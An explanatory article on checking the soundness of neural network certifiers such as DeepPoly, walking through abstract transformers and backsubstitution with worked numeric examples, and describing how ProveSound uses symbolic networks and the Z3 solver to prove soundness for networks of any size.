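# Checking soundness claims about all neural networks with symbolic networks and SMT solvers

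## Network certifiers and what it means for one to be sound

A neural network certifier is a program that takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that the network's output has some property for every input in the set. It computes bounds on the values inside the network, and it is sound if those bounds contain every value the network can produce. An unsound certifier can return a "proof" of something false, which leaves anyone who relies on it worse off than having no proof.

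The network is one of the program's arguments. Calling a certifier sound is therefore a claim about every network that anyone could feed to it, including networks nobody has trained yet, and no amount of testing settles a claim like that. Researchers have mostly settled it with pen and paper. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, describe an automatic alternative, ProveSound, which turns the claim into a formula for a general-purpose logic solver. ("DNN" is short for deep neural network.)

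### Networks as graphs

For a certifier, a network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a neuron and holds one real number. Input neurons get their numbers from outside, for instance one per pixel of an image. Every other neuron computes its number from the neurons that have edges leading to it. The usual names are curr for the neuron under consideration and prev for the neuron or neurons that feed it. A few operations account for much of what real networks do:

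- Affine: curr = b + w1·prev1 + … + wn·prevn. The weights w and the bias b come from training. Fully connected layers and convolutional layers both consist of affine neurons.
- ReLU (rectified linear unit): curr = max(0, prev). Positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero.
- Max: curr is the largest of its inputs. Image networks use this in "max-pooling" layers.

A ReLU has exactly one input, while an affine neuron may have thousands. Other operations exist, such as the S-shaped sigmoid function.

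This definition allows edges to skip layers, so it covers residual networks (ResNets) as well as plain fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input only from the layer just before it.

### What a certifier has to prove

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) writes the general task as a pair (φ, ψ), where every input in the set φ must produce an output in the set ψ. The standard example is classifier robustness. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines local robustness as the requirement that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input get the same label. For example, a network that labels a picture as a 7 should still do so if each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker.

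A certifier has to treat the whole set of images at once because there are too many to test one by one. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel gives 2^784 images.

An annual competition tests such programs on tasks that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. This program combines a search that splits the problem into cases with linear bound propagation, the family of methods that includes the example below. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

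### DeepPoly

Most certifiers of this kind rest on abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. The idea is to run a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. DeepPoly, the certifier in the 2019 paper, is the usual textbook case, and the ProveSound paper uses it as its running example too. (Gagandeep Singh, who led the DeepPoly work, is a co-author of ProveSound, whose first author is Avaljot Singh.)

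DeepPoly attaches an abstract shape to each neuron n, a record with four members (l, u, L, U). The first two are plain numbers. The other two are polyhedral bounds, meaning linear expressions over other neurons, such as 0.5·x3 + 1. The shape comes with a property P, which states what the record is supposed to guarantee:

P: l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U.

For each network operation there is an abstract transformer, a rule that computes the shape of curr from the shapes of prev. The ReLU transformer has three cases:

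- If prev can never be negative (l ≥ 0), the ReLU changes nothing. The new shape keeps prev's l and u and sets L = U = prev.
- If prev can never be positive (u ≤ 0), the output is always zero, and so are all four members.
- If prev can have either sign (l < 0 < u), the true graph is a bent line, which no single linear expression matches. The upper bound U is the straight line that joins its two ends, u·(prev − l)/(u − l). The lower bound L is 0. The new numbers are 0 and u.

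In that last case, the 2019 version uses either L = 0 or L = prev as the lower bound, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. The version in the ProveSound paper always uses L = 0. Any line L = λ·prev with λ between 0 and 1 would be sound.

For an affine neuron the linear bounds are easy, because the neuron already is a linear expression: L and U are both b + w1·prev1 + … + wn·prevn. The work lies in getting good numbers l and u out of them. DeepPoly does this by backsubstitution, which for the lower bound goes as follows:

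1. Start with the expression e = L.
2. Replace each neuron in e by one of its own linear bounds. If its coefficient is positive, use its L; if the coefficient is negative, use its U.
3. Repeat until only input neurons remain.
4. Replace each input neuron by its number l if its coefficient is positive, and by u if it is negative. The result is the new l.

To compute a lower bound, backsubstitution replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound, because −3·n is smallest when n is largest. For an upper bound, the replacements are swapped. Backsubstitution takes the most computation of any part of the analysis because it traverses the whole graph backwards for every affine neuron.

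### The same thing with numbers

The first part of the worked example in the DeepPoly paper has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. An affine layer computes x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2. Applying ReLU to x3 and x4 gives x5 and x6, and the output is x7 = x5 + x6.

| Neuron | Operation | L | U | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | input | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 | input | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
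| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −2 | 2 |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | −2 | 2 |
| x5 | max(0, x3) | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x6 | max(0, x4) | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | 0 | 3 |

By the sign rule, the lower bound of x4 uses the upper bound of x2, because the coefficient of x2 is negative. This gives l = −1 − 1 = −2. The input to x5 is x3, which ranges from −2 to 2, so the third ReLU case applies. The slope is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the line is 0.5·(x3 + 2) = 0.5·x3 + 1.

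The simplest way to bound x7 is to add the numeric bounds for x5 and x6, which gives a range from 0 to 4. Backsubstitution gives a tighter upper bound. Replacing x5 and x6 by their symbolic upper bounds gives 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2. Replacing x3 and x4 then gives 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2, which simplifies to x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, x7 is at most 3.

The method is still used. For example, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives a closed formula for the last step when the inputs fill a ball around a point x0. If every coordinate may move by at most ε, the largest value of A·x + b is A·x0 + b plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A. Here that is 0 + 2 + 1·1 = 3 again.

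The true maximum of x7 is 2, because x7 equals 2·x1 when both ReLUs are active and either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one is. DeepPoly can prove that x7 never exceeds 3.5, which the lazy way cannot, but it fails to prove the true claim that x7 never exceeds 2.5. This failure is a loss of precision, and a sound certifier can be arbitrarily imprecise.

In the full example, the network ends in two output neurons, one per label. DeepPoly finds that the first lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not show that the first output is always larger. To prove robustness, DeepPoly adds an affine neuron for the first output minus the second and backsubstitutes from there. It finds that the difference lies between 1 and 4. Since the difference is always positive, the network is robust on this set of inputs.

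### The soundness condition

An abstract element, written a, consists of the shapes of all neurons in the network taken together. Write γ(a) for the set of all assignments of values to neurons that obey every bound in a. Write f for a network operation and f# for its abstract transformer. In the ProveSound paper, f# is sound with respect to f if:

for every abstract element a and every set of values c: if c ⊆ γ(a), then f(c) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

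A transformer is sound if, for any bounds and any collection of values that obey them, applying the operation to the values gives new values that obey the new bounds the transformer computes.

As an example from the table, let a hold the shapes of x1, x2 and x3, and let c contain two assignments, (1, 1, 2) and (0, −1, −1), which both obey the bounds. The ReLU adds x5 = 2 to the first and x5 = 0 to the second. The transformer adds the bounds 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1, which both assignments satisfy, since 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.5. If a programmer had forgotten the "+ 1", the first assignment would require 2 ≤ 1, and one such failure is enough to make the transformer unsound. The error would also affect x7. Backsubstitution from x7 would now give x1, and the certifier would report that x7 never exceeds 1, although the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 make it 2.

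If every transformer is sound, the whole certifier is sound. The input neurons satisfy their bounds because those bounds describe the input set. Each transformer produces correct bounds when given correct ones, and the graph has no cycles, so by induction the bounds are correct for every neuron, including the outputs.

A certifier that returned bounds of −∞ and +∞ for every neuron would satisfy this condition but never prove anything.

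Soundness also depends on exactly what P contains, so anyone who checks a certifier, by hand or by machine, checks it against a stated P. In 2019 Singh and colleagues defined γ(a) through the linear bounds L and U alone and required, as a separate invariant, that the numbers l and u enclose every value that L and U allow. They warn that setting l = 0 for a ReLU output whose linear lower bound is prev would be incorrect, because prev can be negative and the invariant would break. With the four-part P above, the same bounds are sound, because a ReLU output is always at least 0 and at least prev.

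### Inputs, abstract elements, networks

The soundness condition contains two visible uses of "for every", and there is another one behind them. Written out in full, and with single assignments v in place of sets (a set obeys the bounds exactly when each of its members does), the claim is:

for every network N,
for every abstract element a over the neurons of N,
for every assignment v in γ(a): f(v) lies in γ(f#(a)).

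Users of a certifier care about the innermost quantifier, which ranges over values. The statement "x7 is at most 3" covers infinitely many pairs of inputs, and the certifier itself must account for all of them.

Quantifying over abstract elements makes the statement apply to the rule rather than to a single run. In the example, the ReLU transformer received the bounds −2 and 2, but the rule must also be right for a different input set, which could have produced −0.1 and 7. For one fixed network, this still involves only finitely many unknown numbers. If a linear bound may mention only earlier neurons, as in the 2019 paper, an abstract element over the example's seven neurons consists of 70 numbers: 14 for the l and u of each neuron, and 56 for the constants and coefficients in the linear bounds.

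The quantifier over networks is different because no single list of unknowns covers every network. Adding an eighth neuron increases the 70 numbers to 88, and a thousand neurons require more than a million. The formula's length also depends on the network, as does the length of the computation it describes, because backsubstitution takes more steps in a deeper graph.

For a fixed architecture, though, the check is routine. Singh and colleagues observe that one could represent all neurons and edges of a known network by symbolic variables and then execute the certifier symbolically, which means running it on unknowns instead of numbers. At each branch, the executor follows both sides and records the condition for each. On the seven-neuron network, x5 and x6 can each fall into any of the three ReLU cases, which makes nine combinations. In each combination, the backsubstitution loop runs for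 a known number of rounds, so the executor can unroll it and produce ordinary formulas about real numbers. The weights can also be unknowns, in which case the result holds for every network with that graph.

A soundness proof for one network graph holds only for that graph. Suppose an implementation of backsubstitution assumes that all neurons in an expression belong to the same layer, and silently drops any term from another layer. A check on a fully connected network succeeds because there are no such terms to drop. Adding a skip edge to the example makes the output x5 + x1. The code then drops x1, works back from x5 alone and reports an upper bound of 2, but the output is 3 when both inputs are 1. A ResNet has many skip edges, and a proof for the fully connected case does not reveal the error.

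### What an SMT solver does

The formulas that symbolic execution produces go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values of the unknowns that make a formula true. In the simplest case, each unknown is either true or false. The slides *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, from the makers of the solver Z3, give an example about getting dressed: wear a tie or a shirt, do not wear a tie without a shirt, and do not wear both. The only solution is to wear a shirt and no tie. The "theories" add other kinds of unknowns, including real numbers with arithmetic. For example, the conditions x > 10 and x < 20 are satisfiable together, but x > 10 and x < 5 are not.

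ProveSound uses Z3. According to the guide *Getting Started with Z3*, Z3 returns "sat" if suitable values exist, "unsat" if none do, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which.

A soundness claim does not have this form as it stands. It is about all values, and the solver searches for some. The way round this is to negate the claim. A statement holds for all values exactly when no values make it false, so one gives the solver the negation and hopes for "unsat". For the upper bound in the third ReLU case, with p for the input and c for the output, the question becomes whether there are numbers such that

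l < 0 < u, l ≤ p ≤ u, c = max(0, p), and c > u·(p − l)/(u − l).

The first three conditions describe when the transformer applies this rule, and the last holds when the bound fails. No numbers satisfy all the conditions, so the solver returns "unsat" and the bound is valid. For the faulty rule without the constant term, the last condition is c > u·p/(u − l), and l = −2, u = 2, p = 2 and c = 2 satisfy all the conditions. The solver can return these values along with "sat", giving whoever has to fix the rule a counterexample. An answer of "unknown" would not establish whether the bound is valid.

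A full check assumes that P holds for the neurons already processed, that curr is the result of the operation, and that the transformer has computed the new shape. The solver then searches for values that satisfy these assumptions but violate the conclusion that P holds for the new shape.

### Proofs by hand

The DeepPoly paper proves the same ReLU inequality without a solver. If p is negative, the output is 0, and the line u·(p − l)/(u − l) is never below 0 between l and u. If p is zero or positive, the output is p, so the inequality becomes p ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l). Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling p·u leaves −p·l ≤ −u·l. Since −l is positive, this is equivalent to p ≤ u, which was an assumption.

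The paper needs eight theorems, four for the soundness of the transformers and four for the invariant about l and u. The proof for sigmoid and tanh uses the curvature of the functions. The proof for backsubstitution is by induction. If an expression is a lower bound for the neuron before a round of replacements, the sign rule keeps it a lower bound afterward. Induction also lets a hand proof cover all networks, because the argument for one round does not depend on the number of rounds and so applies to graphs of any depth.

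*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a small language for specifying certifiers, reports that developers still usually prove soundness by hand and that this takes an extensive mathematical background. The 2025 paper adds that the need for such proofs confines the design of certifiers to a small group of experts.

Its more practical complaint is that a published soundness proof doesn't cover the changes people later make when they implement a certifier, such as stopping backsubstitution a few layers back to save time. Such a change alters the mathematics, sometimes unintentionally, so the modified certifier needs its own proof, even though it may well be sound.

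## Replacing every possible network with one symbolic network

A single formula can cover all networks by describing one network that contains all the others. This network has N neurons in a fixed order, with an edge to each neuron from every earlier one. Every edge has an unknown weight, and a weight of zero means that the edge does not exist. Setting the right weights to zero turns this complete graph into any network with at most N neurons.

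The ProveSound paper by Singh and colleagues puts a modest network at 10,000 neurons, which gives the complete graph around 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million edges, or 50 million if each pair of neurons is counted only once. DeepPoly needs N² + 3N numbers to describe the shapes of N neurons (70 for seven neurons), so 10,000 neurons add about another 100 million unknowns. A query of this size would make current solvers fail or run for an impractically long time. Symbolic execution would also have to follow the three cases of every ReLU, which makes up to 3^1000 combinations for a network with 1,000 ReLUs. Even if a solver did finish, the result would hold only for networks of up to 10,000 neurons.

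Each step of the certifier uses only a small part of this graph. When DeepPoly processes a ReLU neuron, it takes the numbers l and u of a single input and produces bounds in terms of that input. The other 9,998 neurons don't affect the result. This suggests checking the certifier one neuron at a time.

### One neuron at a time

A certifier's run on a network is a sequence of steps. In each step it picks a neuron, curr, applies the transformer for that neuron's operation, and overwrites curr's shape with the result. Any choice of input fixes the value of every neuron, and the property P then has to hold for all of them. The previous section gave the induction in outline. Written out over the steps, it has two parts:

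- Base case: P holds for every neuron before the first step.
- Inductive step: if P holds for every neuron before a step, it holds for every neuron after it.

Whoever runs the certifier is responsible for the base case. The shapes of the input neurons must describe the input set correctly. A neuron that the certifier has not reached yet can start with the bounds −∞ and +∞, which hold for any number. ProveSound guarantees that if the shapes satisfy P at the start, the transformers preserve P.

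If the initial bounds are wrong, the result can be wrong even if every transformer is correct. In the seven-neuron example from the previous section, suppose the analysis starts with x1 between −1 and 0 when it really ranges up to 1. DeepPoly then computes that x3 and x4 lie between −2 and 1, gives x5 and x6 the upper bounds (x3 + 2)/3 and (x4 + 2)/3, and substitutes back to get (2·x1 + 4)/3 as an upper bound for x7. Since it takes x1 to be at most 0, it concludes that x7 is at most 4/3, but the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 make x7 equal to 2.

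The inductive step is easier because a transformer changes only the shape of curr. Every other neuron keeps its value and its recorded bounds, so P still holds for it. This is true even if another neuron m has a bound that mentions curr, such as m ≤ 2·curr + 1. The bound refers to the value of curr, which the network computes and the certifier cannot affect, so if the inequality held before the step, it holds afterwards.

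That leaves P for curr itself, with its new shape. For each operation f, the claim to prove is now:

if P holds for curr, for prev and for every other neuron whose shape the transformer reads, and curr = f(prev),
then P holds for curr with its new shape.

The proofs no longer depend on the network's size or depth. Separate proofs for ReLU, affine neurons and max together cover every network made of these operations, in any arrangement. The same goes for operations composed of simpler ones. Singh and colleagues say that attention layers, the central component of language models, can be composed from operations such as addition and multiplication, and that transformers can be composed in the same way.

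The induction also works for any order of steps, because it assumes P for all neurons, whether or not the certifier has visited them. The order affects how tight the bounds are, but not whether they are correct. If a certifier processed a neuron before its inputs, it would have only −∞ and +∞ as bounds on those inputs, and the bounds it computed would be correct but too loose to be useful. A certifier may also visit a neuron twice, as Vegas, one of the certifiers that Singh and colleagues check, does by making passes in both directions through the network.

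### ConstraintFlow

Proving the claim for a transformer requires knowing exactly what the transformer computes, which is hard to determine from the code that people run. The commonly used libraries, ERAN, ELINA and auto_LiRPA, are large programs in general-purpose languages. Singh et al. (2024) describe the traditional style of implementation, in which a neuron is an object in memory and a linear bound is a large array that refers to these objects by pointers. A proof about this code would have to deal with memory addresses as well as inequalities.

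The ProveSound paper argues that general tools for proving things about programs, such as the verifier built into the Dafny language, don't fit here. To use one, someone would first have to separate the certifier's mathematics from the rest of the library, and then model how the algorithm behaves on an arbitrary network, which is the original problem.

ProveSound instead checks certifiers that somebody has written in ConstraintFlow, a small language made for the purpose. A ConstraintFlow program contains the mathematics of a certifier and very little else. It has these parts:

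| Part | What the user writes | For DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | the fields of the record and the property P | numbers l and u, linear expressions L and U, and four inequalities |
| Functions | helpers for the transformers | the sign rule for replacing a neuron by its bounds |
| Transformer | for each operation, one expression per field of the new shape | the affine rule and the three ReLU cases |
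| Flow | the direction, the order of the neurons and when to stop | forward, lowest layer first, up to the output |

`curr` is a placeholder for the neuron a rule is being applied to. The user writes the ReLU rule once, for a single neuron, and the Flow line applies it to every ReLU neuron in the network. `prev[u]` is the field `u` of the input neuron. An affine neuron's linear bound is `prev.dot(curr[w]) + curr[b]`, the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias.

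Linear expressions over neurons have their own type, PolyExp, so a user can add two of them with a plus sign and never handles an array. A similar type, SymExp, is for certifiers that use zonotopes. Zonotopes describe a neuron's possible values with noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, 3 + 2·ε1 − ε2 covers the values from 0 to 6.

The most important construct for what follows is `map`, which takes a linear expression and a function, applies the function to each neuron and its coefficient, and adds the results to the constant term. The DeepPoly helper function `replace_upper` takes a neuron n and a coefficient c and returns c·n[U] if c is at least zero and c·n[L] otherwise. Calling `map` with `replace_upper` therefore performs one round of backsubstitution.

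A similar function, `concretize_upper`, substitutes the numeric bounds. For x7 in the example, applying `replace_upper` once and then `concretize_upper` gives an upper bound of 4. Applying `replace_upper` twice before `concretize_upper` lowers the bound to 3, the same as DeepPoly's. Someone who wants a faster certifier and accepts the looser bound can change one expression and then check the new version.

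Full backsubstitution needs as many rounds as the network has layers. `traverse` handles this by repeating `map` until a stopping condition holds. The number of rounds varies from network to network, so ProveSound doesn't run this loop on unknowns. Instead, the user supplies an invariant, a statement about the expression that holds before the loop and that each round preserves, and ProveSound has Z3 check both parts. Users never write loops themselves. Avaljot Singh explains in a short paper on the language that explicit loops hinder automatic verification and compiler optimisation.

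Singh and colleagues presented the first version of ConstraintFlow, a preliminary design explained mostly through examples, at a static analysis conference in October 2024. It could express DeepPoly in 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation, and it already included a bounded soundness check. It lacked a formal semantics, an exact definition of what each construct does, which they left for future work. Without one, the claim that a specification is sound has no precise meaning, because nobody has defined what the specification computes.

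The 2025 paper gives ConstraintFlow a grammar, a type system and two sets of rules for running a program. The operational semantics defines what a program does to a given network with given shapes. The symbolic semantics, which ProveSound executes, defines what the program does when the values and shapes are unknowns. The type system catches simpler mistakes early, such as a transformer that returns a linear expression for a field that the shape declares to be a plain number. Singh and colleagues also prove that every program that passes the type check terminates on every finite network.

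ProveSound, which checks specifications, became available in January 2025 as a software artifact, *ProveSound* (2025). ConstraintFlow alone cannot run a certifier on a real network, and Singh and colleagues later built a separate compiler, Neuton, to do that.

### Creation

For each operation, ProveSound builds a symbolic network, a small graph of neurons with unknown values and shapes. This graph represents whatever part of a real network the transformer uses. For ReLU, the graph starts with two neurons, prev and curr, joined by an edge.

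Each neuron gets an unknown for its value and one for each field of its shape. With DeepPoly's four fields that makes ten unknowns in all, leaving aside data such as the layer number, which get unknowns too. ProveSound then records what it may assume about them:

- P(prev): the value of prev obeys the bounds in prev's shape.
- P(curr): the value of curr obeys the bounds in curr's old shape.
- curr = max(0, prev), which is what the edge means.

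P(curr) concerns the shape curr had before the step, while the conclusion concerns the shape the transformer computes, so assuming P(curr) isn't circular. The assumption makes no difference for DeepPoly's ReLU transformer, which doesn't use curr's old shape, because any value of curr obeys some bounds. It can matter if a certifier returns to a neuron and uses the old bounds to compute better ones.

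The fields L and U are linear expressions, such as 0.5·x3 + 1, but each starts out as a single unknown number. This works because an expression has a definite value once all neurons have values, and P only compares that value with the neuron's own. For example, if prev is 1 and its lower bound L evaluates to −0.5, then L ≤ prev holds however many terms L has.

The symbolic network is now complete for the standard DeepPoly ReLU transformer, because all three cases use only `prev`, `prev[l]` and `prev[u]`. It needs ten unknowns, while the complete graph would need about 200 million.

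An affine neuron has many inputs, so its symbolic network starts with a fixed number k of neurons, prev1 to prevk. Each has an edge to curr, and there are no edges among them. Because k must be chosen in advance, the proof's coverage is limited, since a real layer may have more than k neurons.

### Expansion

Two neurons are not enough if the transformer looks inside a linear expression. Singh and colleagues show this with a modified ReLU transformer of their own, and they follow the case in which prev can never be negative. The standard transformer sets both L and U of curr to prev. The modified one skips prev and goes further back. It takes prev's upper bound and replaces each neuron in it according to the sign rule:

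curr[U] = prev[U].map(replace_upper)

The lower bound works the same way, with `prev[L]` and `replace_lower`.

According to the paper, this version is faster but slightly less precise. The speedup makes sense because the new bounds mention neurons further back, so later backsubstitution that reaches curr has less of the network left to cross. A small example shows the loss of precision. Let x1 be an input between −1 and 1, let prev = x1 + 2, and let curr be the ReLU of prev. Since prev is at least 1, curr always equals prev. Suppose we want an upper bound on curr − prev. The standard transformer replaces curr with prev, everything cancels, and the bound is 0. The modified transformer has already replaced x1 with 1 and stored the bound 3 for curr. Backsubstitution therefore starts from 3 − prev, which becomes 1 − x1, and gives a bound of 2. This bound is still correct, since curr − prev is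 always 0.

To run the modified transformer on unknowns, ProveSound has to evaluate `prev[U].map(replace_upper)`. The function `replace_upper` needs a neuron and a coefficient, and a single unknown number contains neither. ProveSound therefore expands it. It replaces the one unknown by an expression,

prev[U] = x0 + x1·n1 + x2·n2,

in which x0, x1 and x2 now denote unknown coefficients (they have nothing to do with the inputs of the earlier examples) and n1 and n2 are new neurons. The new neurons join the symbolic network. Each gets an unknown value and a shape made of fresh unknowns, and ProveSound assumes P for both.

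| Stage | Neurons | prev[U] | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After creation | prev, curr | one unknown number | P(prev), P(curr), curr = max(0, prev) |
| After expansion | prev, curr, n1, n2 | x0 + x1·n1 + x2·n2 | the same, with P(n1) and P(n2) added |

The transformer can now run, and it computes the upper bound as x0 plus two terms. The first is x1·n1[U] if x1 is at least zero and x1·n1[L] if x1 is negative. The second has the same form for n2. The bounds n1[U], n1[L], n2[U] and n2[L] each remain a single unknown because the transformer doesn't use their internal structure.

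A proof by hand shows why P has to hold for the new neurons. In this case curr equals prev, and P(prev) gives prev ≤ x0 + x1·n1 + x2·n2. If x1 is positive, P(n1) gives n1 ≤ n1[U], so x1·n1 ≤ x1·n1[U]. If x1 is negative, P(n1) gives n1 ≥ n1[L], so x1·n1 ≤ x1·n1[L]. The same holds for n2, so curr is at most the new upper bound. Without P(n1), n1[U] could be any number, and the solver would find a false counterexample in which n1 is 5 and its upper bound is −100.

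With the assumptions in place, a counterexample points to a real mistake. Suppose a programmer forgets the sign rule and always uses n[U]. Let prev and curr both be 0, and let prev[U] be −1·n1 with n1 = 0 and n1[U] = 5. All the assumptions hold, but the faulty transformer computes −5 as an upper bound for curr, which is 0.

Expanding this one bound raises the number of unknowns from 10 to 22, because three coefficients replace one number and each of the two new neurons adds a value and four fields. The lower bound needs its own coefficients. This example adds two neurons, but in practice ProveSound adds the number set by the parameter n_sym. The proof is therefore limited by both n_sym and the number of inputs.

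ProveSound decides what to expand by static analysis, which means that it works through the text of the transformer before executing the transformer as a whole. It looks for `map`, `traverse` and function calls. On finding `e.map(f)` it goes through these steps:

1. Do whatever expansion the expression e itself requires.
2. Make sure that the result of e is a sum of explicit terms, adding neurons if necessary.
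3. Execute e symbolically to get the terms.
4. For each term, examine the body of f in the same way, since f may contain a `map` of its own.

ProveSound doesn't expand a bound that is already a sum of explicit terms, and it doesn't add a neuron that is already present. A transformer that applied `replace_upper` twice would need another round of expansion for the bounds of n1 and n2. So the symbolic network grows with the number of levels that the transformer's text refers to, regardless of the real network's depth. The procedure for a zonotope certifier is similar, but the new terms are noise symbols, each assumed to lie between −1 and 1.

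### Why the new neurons have no edges

The symbolic network doesn't specify how n1 and n2 relate to each other or to prev, apart from the bound in which they appear. In a real network, one might feed the other, or both might feed prev. They could be almost anywhere, because a polyhedral bound can include neurons from any layer, and after a few rounds of backsubstitution it often includes neurons far from the one it describes.

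Every edge adds an assumption. If ProveSound drew a ReLU edge from n1 to n2, the solver would only check values where n2 = max(0, n1), and the proof would not cover networks without that edge. Without edges, the solver checks all values that agree with P. These include every combination that real networks produce, whatever edges those networks have, so the proof applies to all real networks.

This makes the check stricter than it would be for one particular architecture. For example, an affine neuron might add two inputs, curr = prev1 + prev2, and a transformer might report the larger of their two upper bounds as the new upper bound u. That is wrong for most networks, but it works if prev1 = max(0, x) and prev2 = max(0, −x) for the same x, because one of the two is then always zero. In the symbolic network, nothing connects prev1 and prev2, so the solver can set both to 1, with upper bounds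 of 1, and their sum of 2 exceeds the reported bound of 1. ProveSound therefore rejects the transformer. This is the right result because the certifier would apply the same rule to networks in which the two inputs are unrelated.

A transformer that fails on unconnected neurons with strange but valid bounds violates the soundness condition as stated, so rejecting it is justified even if the case never comes up in practice. Neurons without edges between them are common in real networks. Any two input neurons are an example, as are any two neurons in the same layer of a fully connected network. The condition also covers all abstract elements, including those that no sensible certifier would produce.

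### An older idea from program testing

Singh and colleagues say the closest relative of expansion is a known technique in symbolic execution, which adds parts of a data structure only when a program needs them. Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser used it for Java programs that work on lists and trees in *Generalized Symbolic Execution for Model Checking and Testing* (2003), and called it lazy initialisation. They faced a similar problem, because a method that takes a linked list has to work for lists of every length, and no single set of unknowns describes them all.

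Their algorithm starts with one object with empty fields. When the program first reads a field that holds a number, the algorithm fills it with a new unknown. When the program first reads a field that refers to another object, the algorithm tries three possibilities: the reference is null, points to a new object with empty fields, or points to an existing object. If a choice violates the method's precondition, such as a requirement that the list have no cycles, the algorithm discards that choice and backtracks.

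The example method puts the first two nodes of a list in order. Seven symbolic executions cover every list the method could receive, including lists with thousands of nodes, because the method never reads past its reference to the third node. After a check for null was removed from the code, the analysis reported that the method crashes on a list with one node. Adding the precondition that the list has no cycles reduces the number of executions from seven to four.

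In ProveSound, P has the role of the precondition, and the neurons that the transformer never accesses correspond to the rest of the list. The methods differ because the programs they analyze behave differently. Khurshid and colleagues need the third possibility because two Java references can point to the same object, so a change made through one is visible through the other. A ConstraintFlow transformer, by contrast, computes its results from the old shapes and changes only the shape of curr. If two symbolic neurons correspond to the same real neuron, the solver can give them equal values and shapes, without trying the cases separately.

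Lazy initialisation also happens while the program runs, and a loop over a list can keep creating new nodes forever. Khurshid and colleagues can prove a program correct only if the tree of its executions is finite and the conditions on its data are decidable. ProveSound bases its expansion on the transformer's text, which is finite, and uses a user-supplied invariant instead of running the loop in `traverse`.

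The Java setting is easier in one respect, because the class definition fixes which fields an object has. A list node, for example, has exactly one reference to a next node. A neuron can have any number of inputs, and a linear bound can have any number of terms, so ProveSound has to set both numbers before it can generate a formula.

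## Why the proof covers real networks, and up to what size

The solver works only on the symbolic network. For its result to apply to real networks, every run of the certifier on a real network must match the symbolic run under some choice of values for the unknowns. Then, if the solver has ruled out every choice of values that violates P, no real run violates P. Singh and colleagues define this link precisely as a relation they call over-approximation.

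### When a symbolic network over-approximates a real one

Their example is a neuron n in a real network with this shape:

l = −1, u = 3, L = 4 + 5·n1 + 6·n2, U = 3 − 2·n1.

The symbolic network is the expanded one from the modified ReLU transformer. In it, prev has one unknown each for l, u and L, and its upper bound U is the expression x0 + x1·n1 + x2·n2. The symbolic and real networks match if l = −1, u = 3, x0 = 3, x1 = −2 and x2 = 0, and if the unknown for L equals the value of 4 + 5·n1 + 6·n2. Setting x2 to 0 lets a symbolic expression with two terms also cover a real one with a single term.

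The definition sorts the unknowns into three groups.

| Group | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | constants: numeric bounds and coefficients | l, u, x0, x1, x2 |
| Y | neuron values and noise symbols | n, n1, n2 |
| Z | whole expressions that a single unknown represents | L |

The symbolic network over-approximates the real one if

there exist X such that for all Y there exist Z such that C holds and every entry of the symbolic network equals the matching entry of the real one.

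C stands for the assumptions attached to the symbolic network, which are that P holds for each of its neurons and that curr = f(prev). The symbolic network only has to match part of the real network.

As written, "for all Y" includes n = 100, where C fails because it contains the condition n ≤ 3. The definition therefore makes sense only if Y ranges over values that the real network can produce and that satisfy the bounds recorded before the step. The induction over neurons provides that assumption.

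Group Z has to come after group Y because the value of an expression depends on the neurons in it. For example, the bound L equals −1 when n1 = −1 and n2 = 0, but −2 when n1 = 0 and n2 = −1, so no number chosen in advance could match both.

X has to come before Y because a certifier's coefficients stay the same whatever the input is. Suppose the real expression is 2·n1 + 2·n2 and the symbolic one is x1·n1 + x2·n2. If one choice of X must make them equal for all values of n1 and n2, then x1 and x2 must both be 2. If X came after Y, the coefficients could change with the values. At n1 = n2 = 1, for instance, x1 = 5 and x2 = −1 would also match, since both expressions equal 4. But when computing an upper bound, the real run replaces n2 by its upper bound because n2's coefficient is 2, while the symbolic run would use the lower bound because the coefficient there is −1, so the two runs would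 diverge.

### Two runs side by side

The proof follows one step of the certifier on an arbitrary real network and shows that the match survives each stage of ProveSound's procedure.

When it is created, the symbolic network for ReLU contains only the neurons prev and curr. For any ReLU neuron in any real network, prev can be given the value and shape of the neuron's input, and curr those of the neuron itself. The assumptions in C then hold, because the real neuron is the ReLU of its input and P held for both before the step.

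Expansion adds neurons such as n1 and n2 and assumes P for them. In the real network, the bound being expanded is already a sum over particular neurons. The new symbolic neurons take the values and shapes of those neurons, and any surplus coefficients are set to zero. Since P holds for the real neurons, the new assumptions rule out no case that can occur. This works only if the symbolic expression has at least as many terms as the real one.

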